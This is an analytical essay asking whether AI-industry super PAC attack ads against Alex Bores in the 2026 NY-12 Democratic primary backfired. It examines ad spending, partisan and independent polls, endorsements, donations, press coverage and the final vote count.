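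The attackers' head start was less of an advantage than it seems. They introduced Bores to many voters, and first impressions can last, but by early March they had spent less than a quarter of their eventual total. Few people yet planned to vote for him, so there weren't many votes to take away. Early attacks could have cost him a lot of votes only by making it harder for him to win people over later, and his supporters spent most of their money just when those people were deciding.

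The supporters' final few million dollars may have won very few votes, which would bring the two sides' effects closer together. More than $12 million arrived in two weeks in one district, so many people probably saw the same ads over and over. Some people had already voted early by the time the last ads ran, and New York's television stations reach millions of people who live outside the district. But if the effects of ads fade quickly, late spending is the most effective.

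Izaguirre reported that during one break in a televised debate in early June, three of the five commercials were about Bores. The first was Think Big's "bought and sold" ad, and the next two were in his favour. For someone who saw all three, the supporting ads served more as rebuttals to the attack that had just aired than as praise in their own right.

This makes it hard to separate the two effects and subtract one from the other. The robotic-voice ad depended on there being an AI super PAC that was trying to destroy Bores. Without the attacks, the same donors could still have bought the same amount of airtime, but they would have needed another message, perhaps about rents or his record in Albany. If that message had been weaker, the attacks contributed to what the supporting ads achieved, even if the money would have come anyway. If it had been stronger, the attacks hurt him beyond the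 votes they took directly, because they led his supporters to talk about his enemies instead.

The ads on both sides may also have had little effect. Super PACs spent $46 million on local races in New York City's 2025 primary, but they didn't get the result they wanted in most of the competitive races where they spent heavily, according to Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025). Citizens Union wants stricter limits on money in politics, however, and the ads may still have gained votes for candidates who lost.

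Nothing in the spending records suggests that the two sides exactly canceled out, which would be a coincidence. That claim is most plausible for the first half of June, when the two sides had spent about the same amount. Over the whole race, Bores's supporters had far more money and spent more of it near the vote. If the ads for and against him worked about equally well, the AI money as a whole helped him, though he still lost. An argument that it left him no better off would need evidence that the attack ads were unusually effective or the supporting ads unusually ineffective.

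### Did the support do harm?

Bores's rivals tried to make the support look bad. In the June 4 debate, Lasher said that Bores told voters only "half the story" when he complained about the company spending millions to defeat him. The other half, Lasher said, was Anthropic, which was "spending a million dollars to elect him", and a crypto billionaire who was spending $3.5 million. Schlossberg called Bores's proposed regulation "a dream come true" for the industry, which he thought would end up with too much power.

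One of Lasher's figures was too low and the other too high. Jobs and Democracy PAC had by then spent about $3 million on Bores, not $1 million, and the super PAC, not Anthropic, had spent it. Larsen's group had so far reported $1.9 million of its $3.5 million. The accusation still had some force, because Bores was running as the candidate tech billionaires feared while one of his largest backers was a tech billionaire.

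Bores answered by changing the subject to Trump. "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" he asked, and he accused his rivals of spreading Trump's disinformation. He later said he was "terrifying to Trump’s megadonors and apparently to my opponents as well". The ads supporting him made much the same argument, which gave voters a reason to dislike the attackers but no reason to be comfortable with Anthropic's investors.

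Later in the month he gave a better answer. He said the fight was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who wanted to leave them alone, not between two companies, according to 商傳媒's Chinese-language account, *紐約國會初選變AI產業內鬥 企業資金豪擲數千萬美元* (2026). Brad Carson likewise called it a battle of ideas in which both sides had rich supporters. This defence is reasonable but takes longer to explain than "bought and sold".

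Some of Bores's allies seem to have seen the problem too. Shaunna Thomas, a co-founder of the Guardrails Alliance, told The New York Times that the group was not about fighting Leading the Future "with money or another set of billionaires". Instead, it offered Bores support from unions and ordinary tech workers. Its founders presumably stressed the difference because they thought voters cared where the money came from. But they made the point less than a week before the vote and backed it with less than $300,000.

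Bores's supporters may also have hurt him in other ways. Schlossberg complained that fake accounts were promoting Bores online. According to Nguyen, Politico then found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts supporting Bores and evidence suggesting a link to Larsen's group, which declined to comment. Bores couldn't legally coordinate with the group, but the story could still hurt him. His campaign also said that it had never planned to make AI safety the centre of the race, and that the rival super PACs had pushed that label onto him.

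Micah Lasher was not in a strong position to complain about super PACs. He had written a bill to stop their spending, and his campaign called them "an unfortunate reality" on its website, but at the top of a page setting out the message it wanted voters to hear. Campaigns often publish such pages so that friendly super PACs can use the material without any private contact.

Still, the criticism seems unlikely to have lost Bores more votes than about $19 million of advertising won him. Most voters probably saw far more of the ads for Bores than of that debate, and the pro-Bores ads that reporters described were about Trump's donors, not Anthropic or Larsen.

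The last few million dollars are much more likely to have hurt Bores, or at least done him no good. By then voters had seen plenty of ads, so each new one probably helped him very little, while every new report of record spending made Lasher's description of the race more believable. Bores could have gained a lot from the first $5 million of support and still have been better off if his backers had stopped before $19 million.

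## What the polls show about Bores's rise

Polls early in the year gave Bores between 9% and 20%, and he finished with 35% of the vote. If ads moved voters, polls from the months in between should show when he gained support and which candidates lost it. However, most of the pollsters worked for someone with a stake in the race.

At least eleven polls became public between February and June. Schoen Cooperman Research did the earliest ones for Leading the Future. Conway's campaign paid for GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026), and groups backing Bores released Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026). Honan reported *Polling Results* (2026) to a group interested in the rebuilding of Penn Station. Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) lists no client, and it is also unclear who paid for three of the May polls. The sponsors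 with the least obvious stake were the television station PIX11 and AARP, the lobby for older Americans. PIX11 paid for Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* (2026), and AARP (2026) surveyed only voters aged 50 and over.

| Dates (2026) | Pollster | Sponsor | Sample | Margin of error | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
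| Feb 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | Probably Leading the Future | 300 | ±5.7 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
| Feb 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman | Leading the Future | 300 | ±5.7 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| Feb 26–27 | Public Policy Polling | Pro-Bores groups | 608 | ±4.0 (calculated) | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
| Feb 25–Mar 2 | GQR | Conway campaign | 500 | ±4.4 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| Mar 9–13 | Hart Research Associates | Unclear | 404 | ±5.0 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 28% |
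| Apr 16–22 | Honan | Grand Penn Community Alliance | 300 | ±5.6 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| May 6–9 | Hart | Unclear | 400 | ±5.0 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| May 12–14 | GQR | Unclear | 500 | ±4.4 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | 20% (with others) |
| May 11–15 | Tavern Research | Unclear | 910 | ±4.1 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College Polling | PIX11 | 425 | ±4.8 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
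| May 27–Jun 1 | AARP (Siena), ages 50+ | AARP | 416 | ±5.0 | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% | 21% |

The margin of error covers only random variation in who ends up in the sample. If the pollster is sampling the right voters, a candidate's figure should fall within that margin of the true value in 95 polls out of 100. The published margins are for a candidate near 50%. For a candidate at 20% in a sample of 600, the margin is about three points either way.

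### Was he in single digits before the attacks?

Nathan Calvin's case for a backlash starts with a claim he made to Axios, that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Only one of these polls had Bores below 10%, and its pollster began calling voters on February 4. That was eleven weeks after Leading the Future named him as its target and about two months after the group's first attack ad.

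No public poll seems to predate the attacks. Calvin may have seen private ones, and his claim is plausible even if he didn't, since few voters can name a state assemblyman from another part of Manhattan. Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist, says in *AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026) that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before the AI companies went after him. But without a figure for November, we can't tell how much he gained or lost during the first two months of attack ads, before the supporting ads began.

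Schoen Cooperman, Leading the Future's own pollster, had Bores at 9% in its first poll and 11% in its second, about two weeks later. Attack ads ran between the two polls, so the firm found no sign that they were reducing his support. But the 9% represented 27 of 300 people, and a real fall of two points or a real rise of six could easily have produced the same figures.

### Twenty per cent or eleven?

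In March both networks gave polls to Transformer that they said showed their ads were making a difference. Public First Action's poll had Bores leading with 20%, while Leading the Future's had him at 11%, twelve points behind Schlossberg. Public First Action's figures match those of a Public Policy Polling poll, though Patch's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress* credited that poll to Dream NYC, another group supporting Bores.

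Chance can't plausibly account for the gap. The samples had 608 and 300 people, so the standard error of the difference between the two figures is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 608 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 300) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. If both pollsters had drawn at random from the same voters, a gap of more than about 4.8 points would turn up only one time in twenty. A gap of nine points would turn up less than once in a thousand times. Pollsters also weight their samples to match the electorate, which makes the figures somewhat noisier than this formula assumes, but not by nearly enough.

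The two polls were only days apart, so their dates don't explain much of the difference either. The lists of candidates are a more likely explanation. Public Policy Polling offered voters only the four leading candidates, while Schoen Cooperman's list included several who had already withdrawn, according to West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* (2026). Minor candidates took 11% in the Schoen Cooperman poll. Dividing that 11% among the four leaders in proportion to their support would give Bores only about two more points.

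GQR's poll for Conway is even stronger evidence against that explanation. It also named just the four leaders, plus "some other" candidate, according to City & State's *Heard Around Town* (2026), yet Bores got only 11%.

The pollsters may have made different assumptions about who would vote, but small differences in age or sex would have changed Bores's figure only slightly. Public Policy Polling had him at 31% among voters aged 18 to 45 and 10% among those over 65, and at 29% among men and 13% among women. Moving a tenth of the whole sample from the youngest group to the oldest would have lowered his overall figure by about two points, and moving a tenth from men to women would have lowered it by less than two.

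Selective release probably raised Bores's published figure somewhat. A campaign or super PAC can pay for several polls and publish only the most favorable. Suppose Bores's real support was 15.5%, halfway between the two figures, and his backers published the best of three unbiased polls. On average, that would overstate his support by a little more than one point. Reaching 20% by chance would have taken a great many polls.

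The remaining difference is mostly in how the pollsters reached people. Public Policy Polling got two thirds of its answers by text message and the rest over landlines, while GQR called cell phones and landlines. People who answer a political survey by text may follow politics more closely than most, and Bores did unusually well with such people. In Hart's March poll, he had 19% overall but 38% among voters familiar with all four leading candidates, ahead of Lasher's 24%. A sample with too many well-informed voters would have overstated his support.

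Still, the higher figure looks more accurate, at least by mid-March. Hart had Bores at 19% then, and so did Honan in April, in a poll for a sponsor with no visible interest in AI. Public Policy Polling was also the only early pollster to put Bores and Lasher in the top two, where they finished. The prediction markets did better than any of these polls. Transformer noted in March that they gave Lasher a large lead, while Leading the Future's pollster had him at 6%.

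### The order of events

The timing of Bores's rise depends on which of the early polls is right.

| Period | Bores in the polls | What began |
|---|---|---|
| November–January | No public polls | Leading the Future names him; attack ads from December |
| Early February | 9% | |
| Late February to mid-March | 11%, 20%, 11%, 19% | First supporting ads |
| April | 19% | Endorsement by the union DC 37, in late March |
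| May 6–17 | 21%, 26%, 20%, 20% | Endorsement by the teachers' union; Bores's own first ads |
| June | 35% in the vote | Debates on June 4 and 9; most of the spending on both sides |

If Bores really rose from single digits to 20% by late February, the few remaining explanations include the attacks on him, the press coverage they drew, ordinary campaigning, and the withdrawal of other candidates. The super PACs supporting him had only just started. Our Town's *Alex Bores Picks Up Big Endorsement from DC 37 Union* (2026) reported the endorsement from DC 37, the city's largest public-sector union, a month later. The teachers' union endorsed him in May, according to West Side Spirit's *Early Voting Starts June 13 in Tense CD 12 Congressional Race* (2026), and Bores's campaign told Nguyen that it bought its first ads on May 11.

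If the polls showing 11% were right, most of his rise came later. GQR had him at 11% at the start of March and 26% in the middle of May, a gain far too large to be due to chance. The attackers spent little during those weeks, while his supporters overtook them in spending and both unions endorsed him. That timing makes the supporting money and the endorsements a likelier explanation for his rise than a backlash against the attacks.

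So each network's favourite poll is awkward for its sponsor. Public First's poll supports the view that Bores was already doing well before the network's money could have helped him much. Leading the Future's poll makes it more plausible that the supporting ads worked, and so that the attacks helped him by bringing in donors.

The large increase GQR found for Bores calls for caution. Lasher rose from 11% to 23% in the same two polls, while Schlossberg fell from 25% to 14%. The undecided share also dropped from 33% to at most 20%, perhaps partly because GQR pressed people harder for an answer in May. Hart, the other firm that polled in both months, found Bores rising only from 19% to 21%.

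Every poll of the full electorate from late February to mid-May had Bores between 19% and 21%, except GQR's and Leading the Future's. His support may have been flat for nearly three months. If so, it rose twice, first before the end of February, in a rise that nobody measured properly, and again after mid-May.

Lasher, whom the AI industry did not target, climbed even further, from between 6% and 19% in the February polls to 39%. Our Town credited part of Lasher's revival to Michael Bloomberg's endorsement in March, after which Lasher stepped up his mail and television ads.

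But not every candidate gained support as voters made up their minds. Schlossberg, who had the highest name recognition in Honan's poll, lost about half his early support, and Conway also fell. Fame alone was evidently not enough to win over undecided voters. The two who rose were the ones with more than $10 million of outside money behind them, though both were also sitting legislators with strong local endorsements.

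### What voters had heard about Bores

Two of the polls asked voters what they had been hearing about Bores, the closest any poll came to asking about the ads. In late February, Public Policy Polling found that 55% had seen, heard or read "a lot" or "some" about him lately. Asked about the tone, 56% said it was mostly negative and 9% mostly positive. The attack ads were clearly reaching people, but he was still level with the other leading candidates.

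By mid-March, the balance of what voters were hearing about Bores may have improved. Hart found that 20% of voters had recently heard mostly negative things about him and 14% mostly positive things, while 53% had heard nothing. The two polls' questions differed too much for a precise comparison, but ads supporting Bores had started between the polls.

In the same polls, more voters had an opinion of Bores than of Lasher, but only because more disliked Bores. Public Policy Polling found that 25% of voters had a favourable opinion of each man, while 19% had an unfavourable opinion of Bores and 9% of Lasher. In Hart's poll, 37% felt positive about each man, while 17% felt negative about Bores and 6% about Lasher.

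The attacks may also have led more people to hear of Bores and like him. His years at Palantir might have put off some Democrats even without the attacks.

Honan probably pushed more people to give an opinion in his April poll, so his ratings shouldn't be compared with the earlier ones. His poll had Bores at 42% favourable and 42% unfavourable, which seems to show much worse damage, but it also had Lasher at 38% on both, although nobody had run a comparable campaign against him.

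Nguyen reported that the Bores campaign's internal polling showed voters who had received negative information about him were more inclined to support him. This is the most direct evidence of a backlash among voters, but it comes from the candidate, and no figures were published. The attacks may not have caused the support. People who remember political mail tend to follow politics, and Bores was already strong among those voters. Think Big may also have aimed its mail at people likely to consider him. Separating these possibilities would have required leaving a random group of households off the mailing list and comparing their votes with those of households that received the mail.

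Public Policy Polling's results by age only partly support the campaign's account. Voters under 46 had heard the most about Bores and liked him best, with 40% viewing him favourably and 10% unfavourably. But voters over 65 had heard more about him than middle-aged voters had, and they gave him less than half as much support. Only 15% viewed him favourably, against 26% unfavourably. The youngest and oldest voters had very different opinions of him, even though the publicity was equally negative for both groups.

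This leaves open the possibility that the attacks helped Bores early and hurt him late. In a crowded field with a third of voters undecided, a candidate can reach 20% even if many other voters dislike him, but he needs some of those voters once the race narrows to two people. Voters who left Schlossberg or Conway in June had heard bad things about Bores but few about his remaining rival.

### From the last polls to the vote

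The Emerson poll in mid-May had Lasher at 22% and Bores at 20%, while the three other May polls all had Bores in first place. Nguyen noted on the day of the primary that no ordinary public poll of the whole electorate had followed the Emerson poll.

AARP's poll of older voters came later. PoliticsNY's *NY-12* (2026) reported it on June 11, about ten days after the interviews ended. Lasher led Bores 32% to 21%, a gap too large to be explained by chance. In Hart's March sample, 62% of likely voters were 50 or older. If the June electorate was similar, Bores would have needed a lead of about 18 points among younger voters to tie Lasher. Emerson had found both men's support spread across age groups, so a lead that size was far from certain.

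Between Emerson's poll and the vote, Bores gained fifteen points and Lasher seventeen. Much of this can be explained without persuasion by ads. If Emerson's undecided voters had split in proportion to the candidates' existing support, Bores would have finished with about 29% and Lasher with 32%. The other six points or so that each man gained came at the expense of Schlossberg and Conway, who finished well below their shares under that split. Voters often leave candidates who seem unlikely to win, and they have good reason to do so in a primary without ranked choices.

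Lasher's lead over Bores grew from two points to four in this period, even though Bores's supporters did most of their spending then and far outspent the attackers. Bores should have closed the gap if that advantage had won him many votes from Lasher.

That is weak evidence against the view that the late supporting money did much good, but one poll can't settle it. The margin of error on the gap between two candidates is larger than on either one's share. For Emerson's two-point gap it was about six points, so Bores might have been anywhere from four points ahead to eight behind in May. Bloomberg was also paying for ads for Lasher, so Bores may have needed his supporters' millions just to keep up.

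### Did enough voters care about AI?

More than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to a Pew survey cited in NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026). In an April poll by The Washington Post, ABC News and Ipsos, 51% trusted neither party to handle AI. But the issue ranked only 29th of 39 in the Blue Rose Research survey that Rogelberg cited.

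Alyssa Cass, a spokeswoman for Bores, argued that the attacks changed this. She told Nguyen that the campaign had expected to work hard to make AI matter in the district, but that Leading the Future "started doing that work for us". None of the published NY-12 polls seems to have tested her claim. Public Policy Polling and Hart asked whether people had heard good or bad things about Bores, but not whether AI mattered to them or whether they knew who was paying for the ads.

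Volunteers gave differing accounts of how much voters wanted to talk about AI. In the comments under *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, a supporter's post from two months before the vote, one canvasser recalled that most people who stopped for long wanted to talk about something else. Another said that about 90% were happy to discuss AI in depth after the canvasser brought the conversation around to it.

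AARP asked older Democrats in the district which issue mattered most to their vote, from a list that did not include AI. Threats to democracy came first with 49%, and the cost of living was second with 9%. This helps explain why the ads supporting Bores said so much about Trump's donors. If voters resented a Trump donor's attempt to pick Manhattan's congressman, that would also count as a backlash.

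But only 13% of the same older voters backed Conway, even though he shared their main concern and talked a lot about impeaching Trump.

The low ranking of AI also does less damage to the backlash theory than it seems to, because a ranking across thousands of people can hide a small group who care intensely. Bores lost by four points, so it would have mattered a good deal if even one Democrat in twenty had chosen him because the AI industry opposed him. A poll of 400 people would have included about twenty such voters, but nobody asked them whether that was their reason.

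## Endorsements, donations and press attention

If the attacks made people rally to Bores, some of them should have endorsed him, donated to him or written about him. Unlike voters, these people acted in public and often gave reasons. But Bores built much of his message around his attackers, and endorsers tend to repeat a candidate's message whatever their own reasons for backing him. An endorser who cited the attacks might therefore have backed him without them. The table lists the reasons endorsers gave alongside other reasons that might have been enough for them to endorse him.

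| Endorser | When (2026) | Cited the attacks? | Other reasons to back Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carolyn Maloney, former congresswoman | Early in the year | Yes | Old ally; old rival of Nadler |
| DC 37, municipal union | Late March | No | His record on workers' issues |
| Our Revolution, progressive group | May 6 | Yes | His AI law and left-wing platform |
| United Federation of Teachers (UFT) | May | Yes | Lasher's past work for charter schools |
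| Humane World Action Fund, animal welfare group | May 27 | No | His record on animal welfare |
| Matthew Yglesias, commentator | By mid-June | Yes | His promise to regulate AI |
| Chi Ossé, City Council member | By mid-June | Unknown | Unknown |

### Our Revolution and the left

Our Revolution, which grew out of Senator Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, opened its endorsement by saying that "Big Tech billionaires are spending millions to stop Alex Bores" and that this "tells you everything you need to know".

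Our Revolution endorsed Bores despite a serious disagreement over Israel. The group opposes American military aid to Israel, and Bores has resisted putting conditions on that aid. Schlossberg, who then led most polls, had taken a harder line on Israel than Bores, according to Jewish Insider's *Bernie Sanders-aligned Our Revolution backs Bores in race for Nadler seat*. Our Revolution praised Bores for taking on tech money and not running on "empty personality politics", presumably a criticism of Schlossberg. The group must have cared a great deal about something other than Israel, so its endorsement is some of the better evidence that the attacks won Bores an ally.

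Our Revolution may have endorsed Bores because of his law, though. The group also published a shorter case for him in its *Endorsement* listings, which discussed rents, monopolies and healthcare but mentioned neither AI nor the super PAC. The same listings include progressives running in Utah, Georgia and elsewhere in New York City, whom the group backed on similar grounds. The race also had more room on the left after Cameron Kasky, a pro-Palestinian activist, dropped out in January, as JTA's *Potentially carving out left lane, Bores nabs backing of Bernie Sanders-affiliated group* (2026) noted. The attacks may have tipped the decision, but Our Revolution had enough reasons to pick Bores without them.

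Bores distanced himself from Our Revolution over Israel but kept its endorsement. The following Tuesday, at a synagogue forum where some of the audience booed the group's name, he said he disagreed with it about military funding and had told it so before it endorsed him. He was still "happy to partner with" it on regulating AI, according to Jewish Insider's *Bores breaks with Our Revolution on approach to Israel* (2026).

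Our Revolution's endorsement probably lost Bores some goodwill in what Lasher called the most Jewish congressional district in the country. Jewish Insider's *In America’s largest Jewish district, Democratic candidates split over Israel, antisemitic protests* (2026) quotes an unnamed Jewish leader as saying "there's concern now that there wasn't a few weeks ago". Around the same time, people shared a graphic in local Jewish WhatsApp groups that warned of "a Bernie Sanders PAC" backing Bores and called Lasher the clear choice. If the attacks on Bores did bring in Our Revolution, they may have lost him some votes that way.

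Other Jewish leaders were untroubled. Michael Miller, who ran the Jewish Community Relations Council of New York for 36 years, thought the left-wing support for Bores was mostly about AI. He and more than 20 other local Jewish leaders and elected officials signed a letter for Bores, according to The Forward's *Alex Bores’ supporters disagree on Israel. They agree on him*. The head of ActJew, a group that endorsed both front-runners, said the only consensus in the WhatsApp chats was "Bores or Lasher".

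The Forward also found Chi Ossé listed on the endorsements page of Bores's website. Ossé is a democratic socialist who has called on the city's pension funds to divest from Israel bonds, so he too had to overlook a disagreement. But the article gave neither a date nor a reason for his endorsement, so the endorsement can't count as evidence of a backlash.

Matthew Yglesias, a center-left commentator, is a much clearer example of the attacks helping Bores win support. He thought Lasher would make "an above-average House member" but saw "unique value" in a Bores victory, partly because of the message it would send to the super PACs spending against him. Without the attacks, Yglesias would have had much less reason to prefer Bores. Kasky, who also came to support Bores, said that progressives saw "resolve" in him. Neither man's support shows that many Manhattan voters felt the same way.

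Some prominent people and groups on the left did not endorse Bores. Mayor Zohran Mamdani endorsed nobody in the race, according to Fortune (2026). The Working Families Party collected questionnaires from Bores, Lasher and Schlossberg, then declined to endorse any of them. In the spring it hinted that it might reconsider because Schlossberg was gaining ground. It later helped Bores by contributing money to the Guardrails Alliance. Jews for Racial and Economic Justice, a left-wing group, ruled Bores out because he wouldn't support a bill to block some weapons sales to Israel.

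### Carolyn Maloney and the unions

Carolyn Maloney represented much of the East Side in Congress until 2022, when redistricting forced her to run against Nadler and she lost. She endorsed Bores and made the backlash argument directly. If the industry was spending that much to keep him out, she said, "he's exactly the person we need in Congress" (City & State's *Former Rep. Carolyn Maloney endorses Alex Bores*).

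The ads probably did not decide her endorsement. Bores had been her ally since he entered politics and had campaigned for her in 2022. The timing also has two possible explanations unrelated to the ads. She endorsed him one day after Nadler formally endorsed Lasher, and she and Nadler, former colleagues, were still on bad terms. She denied that she had been waiting for Nadler and said she had held off until after her daughter's inauguration as a City Council member.

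Michael Mulgrew, president of the UFT, also brought up the attacks, praising Bores for not backing down and saying that "Big Tech billionaires and their super PAC are trying to silence him". The union's choice was a little surprising, since it has close ties to the West Side Democrats, the political club behind Lasher. But Lasher had once worked for the charter school movement, which teachers' unions generally oppose. City & State's *UFT backs Alex Bores in NY-12* gave that as the likely reason, and noted that the union had also declined to back Lasher for the State Senate in 2016. The union did endorse him for re-election to the Assembly in 2024. Still, his charter school work is enough to explain its choice without the super PAC's attacks, particularly since another credible candidate was available.

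The state teachers' union and PSC-CUNY, which represents City University staff, had already endorsed Bores. When an ActJew board member criticized him for accepting PSC-CUNY's support, he replied that every major candidate had sought it and that his interview had been about education funding and AI regulation.

DC 37 didn't mention the attacks. Its director, Henry Garrido, said that Bores "has been with us when it counts the most" and talked about jobs and wages (Our Town). The Humane World Action Fund (2026) judges candidates only on animal welfare.

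Bores was a sitting legislator who had worked with unions and interest groups for three years, and some of them would have backed him no matter who ran ads against him.

### Money before and after he became a target

Bores entered the race on October 20, 2025, four weeks before Leading the Future named him as a target. He raised $1.2 million in his first 24 hours, according to 314 Action, which has supported him since his first Assembly campaign in 2022. By the end of the year he had raised $2.2 million, more than any rival (City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* (2026)).

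So more than half of that money came in on the first day, and the attacks can account for at most $1 million of it. The real figure must be lower, because some of the rest came in before November 17. A fair test would compare donations in the weeks just before and just after the announcement. The FEC's records give dates for larger donations, so this comparison is possible, but nobody seems to have published one.

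His later fundraising also shows no obvious surge. The website Legis1, in a tally without a clear date, reported that Bores had raised about $2.9 million and Lasher about $2.1 million. City & State reported that Lasher had raised $1.4 million by the end of 2025. If both tallies cover the same period for both men, each raised roughly $700,000 in the months between them, although only Bores was under attack. This is weak evidence against a backlash among donors, because federal law limits what one person can give a candidate, and Bores's keenest supporters may have been close to the limit when the attacks began. Anyone who wanted to give more, as Chris Larsen did, had to use a super PAC.

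Only 12% of the money Bores raised through 2025 came from the district, and almost half came from California. Donors in Berkeley gave 17%, slightly more than donors in all of Manhattan. Lasher's campaign manager sarcastically predicted that the campaign would "get crushed in those Berkeley election districts". City & State traced this pattern of giving to Bores's background in technology and to networks such as effective altruism.

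The percentages understate Bores's local fundraising. He had raised more than $260,000 in the district, which City & State considered in line with his main rivals. Across Manhattan, however, he had raised about $350,000 (16% of his $2.2 million), compared with about $950,000 for Lasher (68% of $1.4 million). These figures only run through the end of December, when Leading the Future had run just one ad, so they can't show whether the later ads affected local donations.

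Bores's campaign used the attacks to ask for money. When City & State asked about the Californian donations, his spokeswoman Alyssa Cass said that "the worst people in America are spending $10 million against Alex" and that he was raising money wherever he could to fight back. The appeal may well have worked on people who already worried about AI. By early June, Anthropic employees had made 56 contributions to him worth $186,000, according to Transformer. OpenAI employees had made 21, worth $57,500, although OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the ads against him. Some of these donors may have been reacting to the attacks, but the RAISE Act alone would have given them a reason to donate.

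### What Bores gained in the press

On November 21, 2025, four days after Leading the Future named Bores as a target, Wired reported in a headline that he thought the attack had backfired. No ad had aired yet, so any benefit by then must have come from the announcement, through news coverage, donations and offers of help.

Traders on the prediction market Kalshi didn't seem to share Bores's optimism. His price had jumped after his first-day fundraising, but it stayed at about 10.5% from early November until after Leading the Future's announcement. The market was small, with about $48,000 traded in all. Traders may have thought the announcement hardly mattered, or they may have expected the publicity to make up for the millions in attack ads that would follow.

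A week before the vote, Bores was still arguing that the group's spending counted in his favor. In The Nation, he called it "in its way, a credential" and, like Franklin Roosevelt in 1936, welcomed the hostility of the rich. But he also wrote that a victory would show that "the spending can be withstood", which suggests that it was an obstacle. A candidate has good reasons to make both arguments, because he wants to persuade voters that his enemies prove his worth and remind supporters that he still needs them.

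Axios wrote that Bores "grew to national prominence as the top target of Leading the Future", and that the contest became the country's highest-profile AI fight. Brown and colleagues called him a "nationally recognized cautionary tale" in an Associated Press story that ran as far away as Winnipeg. First-time congressional candidates rarely get this kind of coverage, and Bores would probably have got less of it if Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC, had not made him its first target.

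Bores would have got some press attention without the super PAC attacks, though probably less, because he was a computer scientist who had written one of the first state AI safety laws. TIME had put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI in August 2025, before he was a candidate. In March 2026, Tom Allon, the publisher of City & State, attributed the attention to Bores's "tech background and AI regulation skills" and didn't mention the attacks (Our Town).

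Nobody seems to have counted the articles about Bores or measured how often people in the district searched for his name. The closest thing to a measure of his local profile is Hart's mid-March poll, in which more than half of voters had heard nothing about him recently, despite the national coverage.

### From allies and attention to votes

There is strong evidence that the attacks won Bores attention, and fairly good evidence that they brought him some allies, especially among donors and commentators who already cared about AI. It is much harder to show that the attention and allies won him votes.

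Most polls showed little change in Bores's support between late February and mid-May, even after the larger endorsements, which suggests that the endorsements didn't move many people during that period. They may have helped him more in June, when voters were making up their minds.

Endorsers also prefer candidates who can win. Bores had reached about 20% in two polls before DC 37 made its choice, so his standing may have attracted the union's endorsement rather than resulted from it. The attacks could still have helped him indirectly, by making him well known enough to look like a contender, which could have won him endorsements and, through them, votes. Each step is plausible, but crediting the attacks with those votes would require evidence for every step.

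The unions could contact their members and send out volunteers as well as announce an endorsement. But DC 37's 150,000 workers are spread across the city, and many probably can't afford to live in NY-12, one of the richest districts in the country.

Maloney campaigned for Bores at a meeting of the Samuel J. Tilden Democratic Club on the night she spoke to City & State. The club is on Bores's side of Manhattan and people there knew them both, but it voted to endorse Lasher.

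## What the vote count shows

In the final count, Lasher finished 4,303 votes ahead of Bores, out of nearly 108,000.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Laura Dunn | 1,477 | 1.4% |
| Patrick Timmins | 330 | 0.3% |
| Chris Diep | 214 | 0.2% |
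| Write-ins | 166 | 0.2% |
| Total | 107,890 | 100% |

Bores remained a major candidate despite the attacks. He got more than three times as many votes as Schlossberg, who had led most of the early polls, and more than everyone who finished behind him combined. But we can't tell from the count whether he would have had 30,000 votes or 45,000 without the ads.

### How close Bores came

Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. That is 2% of everyone who voted and about one in twenty of Lasher's supporters. Without taking any votes from Lasher, Bores would have needed 4,304 more. He could have got them by winning over about 15% of the other candidates' supporters, or by turning out registered Democrats who did not vote. Those nonvoters outnumbered voters by about four to one.

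The attack ads therefore didn't have to be very effective to decide the race. Think Big spent $8.15 million on them. Assuming everything else, including the ads for Bores, would have been the same without them, the attacks lost him the primary if they moved about one voter from him to Lasher for every $3,800 spent. If the voters he lost didn't go to Lasher, the attacks needed to drive away about one for every $1,900. His supporters spent about $510 for each vote he received, and many of those people would have voted for him anyway.

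But the same argument applies to almost anything else that helped Lasher. If Jerry Nadler's endorsement moved 2,152 voters from Bores to Lasher, it decided the race too. In a race this close, several factors could each have made the difference, so showing that one did wouldn't rule out the others.

### A small and elderly electorate

Turnout in NY-12 was 19% of registered Democrats, about 13 points lower than in the 2025 mayoral primary (Hong, Wuthmann and Bergin, 2026, *Voter data shows lower turnout, but pockets of engagement boosted insurgent candidates*). In the neighbouring 10th district, turnout was 18%, down about 14 points. The nearly $40 million of outside money in NY-12 doesn't seem to have brought many extra people to the polls.

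Turnout fell much more among younger voters than older ones. Among NY-12 Democrats over 75, it fell by less than five percentage points from 2025. Across the city's four most competitive congressional districts, turnout among people under 34 was less than half its 2025 level. This must have hurt Bores, whose support in the early polls was strongest among the young. The attack ads are an unlikely cause, since young people also stayed home in districts where he wasn't running.

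Michael Lange, who writes a newsletter on New York elections, examined the early vote the day before the primary in *Predicting Every Block in New York City's Three Closest Congressional Races*. He reported that 38,340 people had voted early in NY-12, which turned out to be a little over a third of the final total. Their median age was 63. The Upper West Side, Lasher's home ground, accounted for 39% of these ballots and the Upper East Side for 29%, although the two had cast almost the same number of early votes in 2025.

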